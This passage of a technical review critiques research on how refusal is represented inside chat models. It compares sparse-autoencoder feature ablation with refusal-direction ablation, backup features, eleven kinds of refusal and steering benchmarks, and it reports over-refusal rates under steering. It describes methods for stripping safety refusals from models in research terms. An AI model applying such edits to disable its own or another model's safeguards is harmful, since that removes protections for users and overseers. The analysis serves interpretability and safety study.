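Some silent features probably do become active, but they may not need the edit for that. The researchers looked for activity on the prompt, and a feature that is silent there could be active in an unedited model's reply, for instance on an apology. It is less certain that the features restore refusal, because the counts of 372 and 103 don't separate refusals from incoherent replies. The paper gives an example of a reply that refuses, but doesn't report how often this happened.

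To study the silent features further, the researchers kept only the prompts on which ablating those features alone had an effect. Taken literally, this is puzzling, because ablating an inactive feature should do nothing. Either some of the features were active somewhere the first check missed, or the researchers meant that they left the silent features out of the edit.

### Compensation elsewhere in language models

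Prakash and colleagues compare their result to the "hydra effect". McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues named this effect in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, and measured how much each later layer raised the score of the word the model had originally predicted.

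After the edit, a later attention layer often raised the score of the most likely word more than it had before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the score. McGrath and colleagues left open whether individual features show the same effect, so their work makes backup features more plausible but doesn't demonstrate them.

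Models can also compensate without a dedicated backup. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found compensation when they removed single attention heads from models in several families. It was generally incomplete, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the effect of the removed head. They estimate that perhaps 30% of it comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model reads from it. Removing part of the stream makes it smaller, so rescaling enlarges what remains.

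The earlier three-feature example shows how this could activate an inactive feature. The harmful prompt had the activation (3, 1, 2), which has a length of about 3.7. Ablating the refusal feature leaves (0, 1, 2), with a length of about 2.2. The danger feature is still 1 before dividing by the length, but its value after dividing rises from 0.27 to 0.45. If a later part of the model responds only when this value exceeds 0.4, it will now respond and may write a new feature to the residual stream.

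The SAEs might also make one refusal signal look like two. An SAE doesn't capture everything in an activation, so some of the refusal signal could remain after the ablation. The SAE at a later layer might represent this weaker signal with a different feature from the one it used for the full signal. The second feature would then appear to take over, even though the original signal was never fully removed.

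### Why the start-of-text token matters

After Prakash and colleagues ablated the active features in Llama, 74% of the silent ones became active on special tokens of the chat format. About 97% of those were active on the start-of-text token, which comes before everything else in the prompt. In Gemma, the backup activity was spread across many tokens, but the start token was still the most common, at 16%.

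Each token in these models can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. The start token therefore receives no information from the rest of the prompt, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains. Its activations can't depend on whether the request is harmful. A feature that switches on at the start token after an edit must be responding to the edit itself, and the same edit would also switch it on for a harmless request.

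A feature on the start token could still affect refusal, because later tokens can attend to it. The researchers tested this by clamping the backup features to high values on that token and giving the models harmless requests. Gemma called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice" and, at a higher value, refused to discuss it. Llama didn't clearly refuse, but some of its replies broke down into repetitions that included the word "no". These results suggest that the features have some connection with refusal, at least in Gemma. But a high clamp can itself produce strange behavior, as it did in Phi-3, and the researchers don't report clamping other features on the same token for comparison.

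Editing activations at the start token could also easily do general damage to the model. An attention head has to distribute a fixed amount of attention among the tokens, and it often puts any that isn't needed elsewhere on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that if a start token always came first during a model's training, removing it removes the sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the sink to a layer at which the first token's activation suddenly becomes very large and points in almost the same direction for every input.

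The SAE features may also be unreliable on this token. Lieberum and colleagues left start-token activations out of the training data for the Gemma SAEs, and He, Shu and colleagues (2024) did the same for the Llama SAEs in *Llama Scope*. Because the encoders were not trained on these activations, a feature that is active on the start token may not have the meaning it has elsewhere.

Alternatively, ablating the active features may disturb the start token and switch on the silent features there, and ablating those too may happen to undo some of the damage. The edit would then need to ablate the silent features to keep the replies coherent, but they wouldn't be a second source of refusal. This seems a serious possibility in Llama. It explains less in Gemma, where most of the activity was on other tokens.

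Two tests that the study does not report could help decide between these explanations. One would ablate random active features and count how many silent features become active. The other would repeat the main edit without changing the start token.

### The cost in text prediction

An appendix compares the cross-entropy loss under the two edits on 100 texts each from Alpaca and the Pile. The losses for feature ablation are averages over the feature sets found for different prompts.

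| Model and edit | Alpaca loss | Pile loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no edit | 1.88 | 3.40 |
| Gemma, refusal direction deleted | 1.93 | 3.46 |
| Gemma, features ablated | 1.83 | 3.55 |
| Llama, no edit | 1.79 | 2.46 |
| Llama, refusal direction deleted | 1.78 | 2.46 |
| Llama, features ablated | 2.17 | 3.35 |

In experiments by Prakash and colleagues, feature ablation gave Gemma a slightly higher loss than directional ablation on the Pile, but a lower loss on Alpaca. In Llama the increase was large, from 2.46 to 3.35, which is like going from guessing among 12 equally likely tokens to guessing among 29. They describe the loss as slightly higher with feature ablation, which is accurate only for Gemma on the Pile. Yeo and colleagues also found that feature edits did more damage than directional ablation in Llama, though the difference was much smaller. Neither the article nor its appendix gives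 benchmark scores, so the effect on tasks such as mathematics is unknown.

The researchers' explanation is that the features represent many directions besides refusal. That doesn't account for the difference between the models, since Gemma's sets drew on far more features in total. Damage to the start token might explain the difference. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 3% when they excluded the first token. If the SAEs encode such a large activation inaccurately, ablating a feature at that token could remove far more than intended.

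### Why redundancy makes refusal a hard target

If backup features exist, testing features one at a time won't find them. In the example with features A and B, ablating either one leaves the refusal in place, so both look unimportant. An experimenter would have to ablate them together, but 110 features form about 6,000 pairs, and 2,538 features form more than three million. Testing pairs might not be enough either, because a backup might have its own backup.

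Attribution patching, the faster method that Yeo and colleagues used, has the same weakness, because a backup feature that is inactive in both runs scores zero. Editing more features as a precaution would cover more backups, but each added feature could also disrupt unrelated behavior.

Backup features are less of a problem for directional ablation because it removes the refusal signal along a direction, whichever feature produced it. A backup feature can still cause refusal only through some other direction.

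Prakash and colleagues designed their third stage to find relationships between features. They trained a factorization machine to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This model gives each feature a short vector and uses the dot product of two vectors to measure how strongly those features interact. They then added features whose vectors resembled those of the features they had already found. The total rose to 2,702 distinct features in Gemma and 556 in Llama, but the harmful-compliance rate fell to 0.31 in Gemma and 0.57 in Llama. They attribute the fall to leaving out the silent features.

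In Llama, ablating only the newly added features removed refusal on 330 of 372 prompts, so there may be no single smallest set that controls refusal. But the new features weren't fully independent of the original ones. Ablating the new features switched off 12% of the original active features on average and reduced the activity of the rest by 81%, which suggests that the new features help to activate the original ones. In Gemma, ablating only the new features removed refusal on 8 prompts.

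The researchers also ranked Llama's features with a linear classifier, which ignores interactions. Ablating the top-ranked features worked on only 101 prompts, which they take as evidence that refusal features interact non-linearly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the factorization machine's ranking started from features already known to affect refusal and the linear ranking did not.

### A different seed gives different features

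The features available to edit also depend partly on chance. A number called the seed sets the random weights from which an SAE's training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

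Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, had about 33,000 features each and shared 42%. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had clear meanings, so a feature that is easy to interpret may not appear in another SAE trained on the same model.

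These SAEs read the output of MLPs, not the residual stream, so the percentages may not apply directly to the refusal studies. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs that keep only the strongest features on each token. He et al. trained the Llama SAEs to keep only the strongest features, with dictionaries of up to about 128,000 features.

Refusal features could be among those that recur when an SAE is retrained. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The stable features mattered much more for predicting text. The unstable ones covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, but each SAE divided it up differently. If refusal lies in such a region, its direction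 could be reproducible even though the individual features are not.

The features with the largest effects can be an exception. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that an average of 47 of the 50 features whose ablation most harmed text prediction had no match in another run. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the top 50 recurred, compared with 56% in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had 62 features that were active almost only on the start token, and 3% of them recurred. Most of Llama's backup features appeared on that token, although Delisle and Tan's SAEs, unlike the public ones, were trained on it.

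Prakash and colleagues acknowledge the instability and recommend repeating their search with several SAEs. If different SAEs gave different sets of features that all ended refusal, the size of any one set would be poor evidence of how compactly the model represents refusal.

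## Eleven kinds of refusal in three models

Chat models decline harmful requests, but they also decline requests that leave out something they need, require an ability they lacks, such as listening to a recording, or ask for something unknowable, such as next month's share prices. If all these refusals depend on the same features, an edit meant to remove safety refusals could also make a model make up an answer when it should say that it can't help. Joad and colleagues compared these kinds of refusal in a paper released in February 2026 and later revised.

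### The prompts and the models

They built 11 sets of prompts from four public collections:

| Collection | Kinds of request the model should decline |
|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | unsafe requests in general |
| XSTest | unsafe requests, contrasted with safe ones that sound dangerous |
| SorryBench | hate speech; help with crimes; inappropriate topics; professional advice the model isn't qualified to give |
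| CoCoNot | requests with safety concerns; incomplete requests; requests with no determinable answer; requests beyond the model's abilities; requests that treat the model as a person |

For each set, they computed a refusal direction as a difference of means, usually from 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 benign ones. The benign prompts came from WildGuardMix for ten of the 11 sets, and from XSTest itself for the remaining set, XSTest.

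The models were the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and, in the revised version, Qwen 7B Chat. To test steering, the researchers put together 200 prompts, split equally among harmful prompts that the unedited model refused, harmful prompts it answered, benign prompts it refused and benign prompts it answered. The unedited model therefore handles half of them correctly, so an edit could raise or lower both refusal and over-refusal.

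The WildGuard classifier labeled each reply as a refusal or non-refusal. On XSTest, it matched the human label for 96.3% of the replies on which annotators agreed, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. It was less reliable on clarifying questions and offers of partial help, which are common responses to incomplete requests.

### How far apart the directions are

In Gemma, the directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Five of the 11 illustrate the range:

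| | WildGuardMix safety | Crime | CoCoNot safety | Beyond abilities | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix safety | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Crime | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| CoCoNot safety | 0.66 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Beyond abilities | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The directions fall into two clusters. One contains the seven kinds that concern safety or content policy, and the other contains the four CoCoNot kinds in which the model can't properly do the task. Directions from separate samples of the same kind had average similarities of about 0.98, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between kinds.

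Some of the distance between kinds of refusal probably comes from differences between the prompt collections, though. The CoCoNot safety direction is closer to CoCoNot's direction for requests with no determinable answer (0.72) than to the safety direction from WildGuardMix (0.66). CoCoNot's directions contrast its own prompts with benign ones from WildGuardMix, so they include any difference in style between the two collections. To check for differences in subject matter, Joad and colleagues sorted the prompts into 18 subjects and found that every kind of refusal covered many of them, but this doesn't rule out an effect of style.

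*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for style with matched prompts. For example, one prompt might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and its partner for the number of a real private individual. Each also had a near-identical version that the model could properly answer. Across 213 of these groups of four, the directions for knowledge refusals and safety refusals had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. This range covers three models and retrained copies of each, and it is well above most of the similarities between Joad and colleagues' two clusters.

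The matching may also make the two kinds look more similar than they are. If a model treats a request for an invented person's phone number as a privacy problem, its "knowledge" refusal is partly a safety refusal. This could help explain why Son and colleagues found that a classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their answerable versions was 80–86% accurate on the knowledge pairs. One trained on the knowledge pairs was only 58–63% accurate on the safety pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

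### One trade-off under steering

Given how much the directions differ, one might expect the safety directions to make a model refuse harmful requests and the others to make it refuse impossible ones. But steering along any of the 11 directions made the models refuse harmful and benign prompts alike. The table gives the ranges for Gemma at four increasing strengths, in percentages:

| Strength | Safety and policy directions: harmful refused | Benign refused | Other directions: harmful refused | Benign refused |
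|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 93–97 | 21–29 | 89–95 | 20–24 |
| Second | 95–99 | 56–82 | 91–96 | 38–40 |
| Third | 99–100 | 96–100 | 94–100 | 47–71 |
| Strongest | 100 | 98–100 | 98–100 | 88–97 |

At the strongest setting, the model refuses nearly everything, so the directions are hard to tell apart. The middle rows are better evidence that the directions share a trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and over-refusing benign ones. At the second strength, the safety and policy directions produced, on average, 98% refusal of harmful prompts and 65% refusal of benign ones. The other directions were weaker and reached similar rates, 97% and 63%, only at the third strength.

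The results at the weakest setting are harder to interpret. According to the paper, both rates start at 50% and rise with strength, yet over-refusal at this setting is only 20–29%. Either weak steering along any of these directions makes Gemma far better at distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones, or the pools don't reflect how this copy of Gemma replied without steering. The second explanation seems more likely.

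The directions overlap, which may partly explain why any of them works. The incomplete-request direction has a cosine similarity of 0.13 to the WildGuardMix safety direction, so moving the activations 100 units along it also moves them about 13 units along the safety direction. This is slightly further than the weakest setting of 10 units.

The choice of direction had a clearer effect on how the refusal was worded. When the researchers asked Gemma for help with stealing, steering along the incomplete-request direction made it reply, "I can't understand what you're saying". The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was an AI without feelings, and the WildGuardMix direction made it call stealing illegal and immoral.

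To check that this difference didn't come from subject matter, Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts behind several directions, keeping the subject but inviting another kind of refusal. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities gave a direction under which 26 of 50 refusals cited the model's limits, up from 6 without steering. Three other rewrites produced a net shift of only 4 to 7 replies towards the intended kind of refusal, and two produced no shift towards it. Joad and colleagues compared these results with the unsteered model, not with steering along the original direction, so it is unclear how much of even the largest change came from the rewriting.

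Son and colleagues also found that steering could change the reason a model gives for refusing. They split each of their two directions into a part shared by both and a part specific to one kind of refusal. In the examples they show, adding the knowledge-specific part made the model cite a lack of information, and adding the safety-specific part made it cite safety. The knowledge-specific part stayed near zero through most of the network and appeared only in the last layers. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then selects a reason. If so, features for the reason would be poor targets for removing refusal, since they would become active only after the model had committed to refusing.

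### Deleting the direction for one kind

Steering can compensate for a poorly aligned direction by adding a larger multiple of it, but ablation can't. If the refusal signal lies along r, ablating another direction with cosine similarity c to r removes only c² of the signal. That is a quarter at c = 0.5, a typical value here, and less than 2% at c = 0.13. So directions that all cause refusal when added may still have little effect on it when ablated.

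Joad and colleagues tested this on a pool of prompts from all 11 sets, and about two thirds of the prompts came from the safety and policy kinds. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the model no longer refused after the edit. The last three rows are directions built from other selections of prompts, and the two mixed ones are averages over five random samples.

| Direction deleted | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 9B |
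|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| XSTest | 91.8 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| CoCoNot safety | 59.5 | 32.0 | 0.4 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Incomplete | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Curated WildGuardMix prompts | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| Equal mix of all kinds | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Mix filtered for clear refusals | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |

In Gemma, no direction for a single kind had much effect. In Qwen, the XSTest direction removed more refusals than any other.

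All the Llama figures are probably too high. According to the appendix, Llama was tested on 256 prompts that a Qwen model had refused, but elsewhere the appendix counts only 203 prompts that Llama itself refused. If those 203 are among the 256, Llama was already answering about a fifth of the prompts before the edit, and the 14.1% for the safety direction could mean that it had no effect.

In the main results, a direction described as mixed removes 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. According to the appendix, the Qwen figure comes from the curated prompts, which are all from WildGuardMix, so that direction doesn't mix kinds of refusal. The other two figures are the best of five samples of the filtered mix. The equal mix did much worse on average, and in Qwen its results ranged from 17% to 64% depending on the sample. Covering many kinds of refusal therefore doesn't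 seem to be enough to produce a good direction.

The text also says that deleting the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, but on the pooled test this removed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals. The conflicting results come from two separate experiments. For the claim in the text, the researchers deleted a single "safety-derived" direction, which they don't identify, and tested it on each of the 11 sets. Gemma then refused at most 15% of the prompts in any safety or policy set, but 34–45% in the other four. For the pooled test, they deleted the direction for each kind of refusal in turn.

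The different prompts can't explain the gap, because Gemma had refused the harmful prompts in both tests before the edit, and the WildGuardMix direction removed only 2.5% of the safety and policy refusals in the pool. The unidentified direction must therefore differ from the WildGuardMix direction. It could plausibly be the curated direction, which removed 95.7% of those refusals.

The curated prompts and the ordinary safety set both come from WildGuardMix. Directions from separate samples of that collection had an average similarity of 0.98 in Gemma, so deleting one should remove about 96% of the other. Yet deleting the directions from these two sets removed 75.8% and 1.8% of refusals. The gap is less surprising for the crime and hate speech directions, which had a similarity of 0.92 but removed 14.1% and 0.4%. Taking the directions from different layers or tokens could produce such differences,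 but the appendix doesn't settle whether it did. Until someone explains them, the weak results for individual kinds are poor evidence that each kind of refusal has its own mechanism.

### A core of features and a long tail

To explain why such different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues turned to SAEs. For Gemma, they used three from Gemma Scope, each for a different layer and each with 16,384 features. These were trained on the chat model, unlike most of that collection. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on refused prompts:

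score = (share of refused prompts on which it is active) − (share of answered prompts on which it is active)

A feature active on 28 of 32 refused prompts and 4 of 32 answered ones would score 0.75. The score does not depend on how strongly the feature is active.

For each kind of refusal, the researchers averaged the decoder directions of the ten highest-scoring features and steered along that average. This is still a dense edit, since it adds the same vector whether or not the features are active. In Gemma, it again raised both refusal and over-refusal. At the strongest setting, the model refused 71–100% of harmful prompts and 65–100% of benign ones. Random features had a much weaker effect.

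The researchers describe this as essentially the same trade-off as with the dense directions. That description fits Gemma at high strength, but Llama did worse. At its strongest setting, Llama refused benign prompts more often than harmful ones for 10 of the 11 kinds of refusal. With the crime features, it refused 98% of benign prompts and 59% of harmful ones.

The features could also rebuild the dense directions. On each prompt, the researchers added up the decoder directions of the top refusal features, weighted by their activations. The average similarity between this sum and the dense direction for that kind of refusal was between 0.85 and 0.97, which is good evidence that the refusal features cover what the dense directions contain. The kinds of refusal still differ. The incomplete-request and XSTest directions are about 94 degrees apart, and their rebuilt versions were typically within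 about 31 and 14 degrees of the originals, so the rebuilt versions must be at least about 49 degrees apart. The two kinds must therefore use different features, or the same features in quite different proportions.

To measure how much the 11 kinds of refusal overlap, Joad and colleagues compared the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each. In the first version of the paper, 591, 517 and 421 features appeared in all 11 lists at the three layers, from earliest to latest. They concluded that refusal has a small reusable core and a long tail of features for particular subjects or styles. GPT-4's descriptions of the core mention harmful content, disinformation, impossible knowledge and questions about the model's own life. Features in the tail concern subjects such as threats, drawing requests and stock tips.

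The size of the core is uncertain. The revised paper raises the number of features found in all 11 lists to about 880 at every layer, which conflicts with its other tables. Any two lists must share at least that many features, but some pairs share only 787, 767 and 731 at the three layers. The original counts don't have this problem.

The overlap may also have little to do with refusal. At the middle layer, the lists for XSTest and for requests that treat the model as a person share 936 features, although their dense directions have a similarity of only 0.24. The lists for crime and CoCoNot safety share fewer features, 789, although their directions have a similarity of 0.89. One possible reason is that lists of 1,000 features are too long. Few of an SAE's features are active on any one token, so fewer than 1,000 may differ in activity between refused and answered prompts. The rest of each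 list would then be features with scores at or near zero, and the software may order ties in a way that puts the same ones in every list. Comparing the ten features used for steering would be a better test of how much the kinds of refusal share.

One could test whether the tail can be edited separately by ablating the tail features for one kind of refusal and leaving the core alone. The paper describes a method for ablating features but reports no results from it, so its evidence on features comes from adding their directions. As with categories of harm, this evidence doesn't show whether editing features could remove one kind of refusal and keep the others.

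### Several directions for the same refusals

Safety refusals alone may involve more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation rather than by averaging activations. They started with a random vector and adjusted it to meet three goals: deleting it should make the model answer harmful prompts, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and deleting it should leave replies to harmless prompts unchanged.

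In seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, deleting the optimised direction removed refusal about as well as deleting the difference of means, with smaller drops in TruthfulQA accuracy. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, accuracy fell from 55.8% to 51.4% with the optimised direction and to 47.8% with the difference of means. So a feature edit that outperforms deleting the difference of means may not outperform other dense edits, such as deleting the optimised direction.

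Wollschläger and colleagues also report that, on XSTest, their direction produced more refusals of unsafe prompts at any given rate of over-refusal. This conflicts with the idea that steering along any refusal direction gives the same trade-off. The result from Joad and colleagues may reflect a limit of averaging, since neither their dense directions nor their averaged features were optimised to avoid refusing harmless prompts.

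With the same search, Wollschläger and colleagues found sets of up to five perpendicular directions in every model tested for which any mixture with non-negative weights also controlled refusal, although the worst mixtures became weaker as the number of directions grew. Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later layers may compute one from the other, and deleting one did change how strongly the model expressed another in later layers. The researchers therefore also looked for pairs in which deleting either direction leaves the other's expression unchanged at nearly every layer.

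Each model had several such independent directions, each less effective than the last. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, deleting more of them together made the model comply more often, and deleting four or more worked better than deleting the difference of means. Deleting several differences of means from different layers brought no such gain. These results would be expected if separate signals add up to a refusal.

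Wollschläger and colleagues found these independent directions for the same harmful requests, so they don't match the 11 kinds, where Joad and colleagues found different directions for different reasons to refuse. Wollschläger's team trained all of its directions towards the same example answers and refusals, which they acknowledge may keep the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms.

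## Features and dense directions on the same tests

Many experiments so far have tested only features, or compared them with the refusal direction under unequal conditions. Luo and colleagues argue that a feature edit isn't convincing when compared only with an arbitrary dense edit or one of unmatched strength. Steering benchmarks avoid part of this problem by giving every method the same tasks and the same judge. The best known, AxBench, covers a wide range of concepts and wasn't designed to study refusal.

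### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2, at two layers of each. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features. It paired examples of each concept, written by GPT-4o-mini, with ordinary replies that didn't contain it.

The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method has to tell whether a passage contains the concept. In steering, it has to make the model work the concept into its replies to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how relevant it was to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

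score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. This penalises an edit that forces the concept in by ruining the text. For each concept, the researchers chose each method's steering strength using five instructions, then scored the method on five others.

The averages over both models and all four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
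|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. ReFT-r1 is the researchers' own method, which trains a single vector for detecting a concept and steering the model towards it.

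Difference of means beat the SAE features on both tasks, but both methods scored far below prompting on steering. Difference of means won on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, and the two methods scored almost the same at the later layer of the 9-billion-parameter model (0.158 and 0.140). ReFT-r1 also adds a single dense vector, yet it scored more than twice as high as difference of means. The method of obtaining a dense vector therefore mattered more than the choice between a dense vector and a feature. Results from Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised refusal directions also support this, though the gains were smaller.

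For the last row of the table, Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. This greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering at all, so a feature that reliably detects refusal may not be a good way to control it.

AxBench provides little direct evidence about removing refusal. Its task is to add a concept to a reply, whereas removing refusal means suppressing a behaviour the model already has. The main SAE method adds the feature's decoder direction to every token, so it doesn't use the SAE to intervene only where the feature is active. Prompting's large lead on AxBench also has little relevance to removing refusal, because a model that refuses a request is declining to do what the prompt asks.

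The SAE scores also depend on whether Neuronpedia's descriptions are accurate. Wu and colleagues say the descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this explains at least part of the poor result. Researchers who study refusal can test what a feature does before they use it, instead of relying on its description.

### Replies about feature selection

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong features. They distinguish features that mainly detect something in the input from features that mainly affect the output. One feature of the first kind was strongly active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did nothing, and amplifying it further made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a feature of the second kind, for hair, made the model mention hair in an otherwise coherent sentence.

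To find output features, they amplify each feature once while the model reads a neutral phrase, and check whether the words favoured by its decoder direction become likely to come next. They then discard features that score low on this test. The table shows their results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, next to AxBench's:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
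| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means, Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Much of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report came before they applied the filter. At layer 31, their unfiltered score was 0.387, compared with 0.140 in AxBench, so about three quarters of the gain came from rerunning the test. They used different instructions and a different judge from AxBench's, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they didn't rerun the other methods. The filter raised their own unfiltered scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

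The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the averages for the other methods include all the concepts. Those methods might also have done better on the easier concepts alone. This difference matters less for refusal, where an experimenter needs only a few good features.

A later test casts some doubt on the filter. *From Input to Output* (2026) selected features with a language model that was given descriptions of what activates each feature and what the feature does to the output. It tested this on 500 concepts at layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and averaged the steering score over stricter and looser selections. Its method scored 30.5% higher than Arad and colleagues' filter, but only 23.2% higher than no filter. If both percentages refer to the same average, the older filter did about 6% worse than not filtering. The unfiltered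 score was 0.140, so even the new method probably reached only about 0.17, close to the 0.178 that AxBench reports for the difference of means at that layer.

Other ways of selecting features have also helped. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, which raised steering scores in all three models tested. The relative gain was largest in Gemma 2 2B and smallest in Gemma 2 9B. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering. Features close to a dense direction trained to detect the behaviour often worked about as well, which may be because an SAE has split one concept among several features.

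Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept Gemma Scope's features but replaced their descriptions. They matched each feature to tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. With these labels, features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA result on several forums, though not as well as prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so the concepts were probably easier. But features mostly caught up with prompting at including the concept, which suggests that bad labels were part of the original problem.

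Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

These tests may favour the wrong refusal features, although the selection results look encouraging. A feature that makes the next word "sorry" would score well on Arad and colleagues' test even if it affected only how a refusal begins, as the opening-word feature in Qwen3 does. In Gemma 2, high scores on that test occurred mainly in the last third of the layers. O'Brien and colleagues' strongest refusal feature in Phi-3 was in the sixth of 32 layers, so a filter like this might have rejected it.

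### Comparisons on refusal itself

An informal course project compared the two approaches on refusal in Qwen1.5 0.5B, the small model in which Kissane and colleagues had studied refusal features. It used harmful instructions from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, but the write-up doesn't include the number of instructions. The dense method was ordinary directional ablation. The main SAE method was to amplify a feature that was strongly active on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones.

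The dense method was about 1.9 times as effective as the SAE method when scored with the HarmBench classifier. Weak amplification had little effect, while stronger amplification reduced refusals but made answers to harmless prompts worse. Combining the two edits was more effective than directional ablation alone, but it slightly worsened answers to harmless prompts.

When the project counted refusals by phrase matching, the ranking changed, and a refusal direction passed through the SAE appeared more effective than the original direction. The project suggests that the SAE may target finer-grained concepts, but it also found that SAE-based edits made replies less coherent. This incoherence is a simpler explanation, because phrase matching counts incoherent replies as successes and the HarmBench classifier doesn't.

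This is weak evidence against features in general. The project amplified a feature associated with harmful prompts rather than ablating one that causes refusal. In this model, some features of that kind are active just before a refusal, so amplifying them could make the model refuse more. Directional ablation also acted at every layer, whereas the feature edit acted at one, and the project did little tuning of either method. Kissane and colleagues' test in the same model was more favourable to features. It deleted the decoder direction of a well-chosen feature.

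Kim and colleagues tested SAE features and the dense direction on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model complied with 41.4% of harmful requests under one SAE method, 8.0% under another and 33.9% under the dense direction. Whether features removed more refusal than the direction therefore depended on which features were chosen.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly phrase matching can mislead on newer models. He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on the chat versions of Qwen3 and tested them by steering the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models towards refusal. Like O'Brien and colleagues, they found candidate features from a single refusal. They then added the best candidate's decoder direction to every token except the first. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained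 a stock refusal phrase. The mixed set combines harmful prompts from several benchmarks with harmless ones from Alpaca.

| Model and edit | XSTest: unsafe | XSTest: safe | WildGuard: unsafe | WildGuard: safe | Mixed: unsafe | Mixed: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, none | 59.5 | 4.4 | 26.3 | 4.3 | 41.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.7B, refusal feature | 76.0 | 9.6 | 40.1 | 18.3 | 66.7 | 10.6 |
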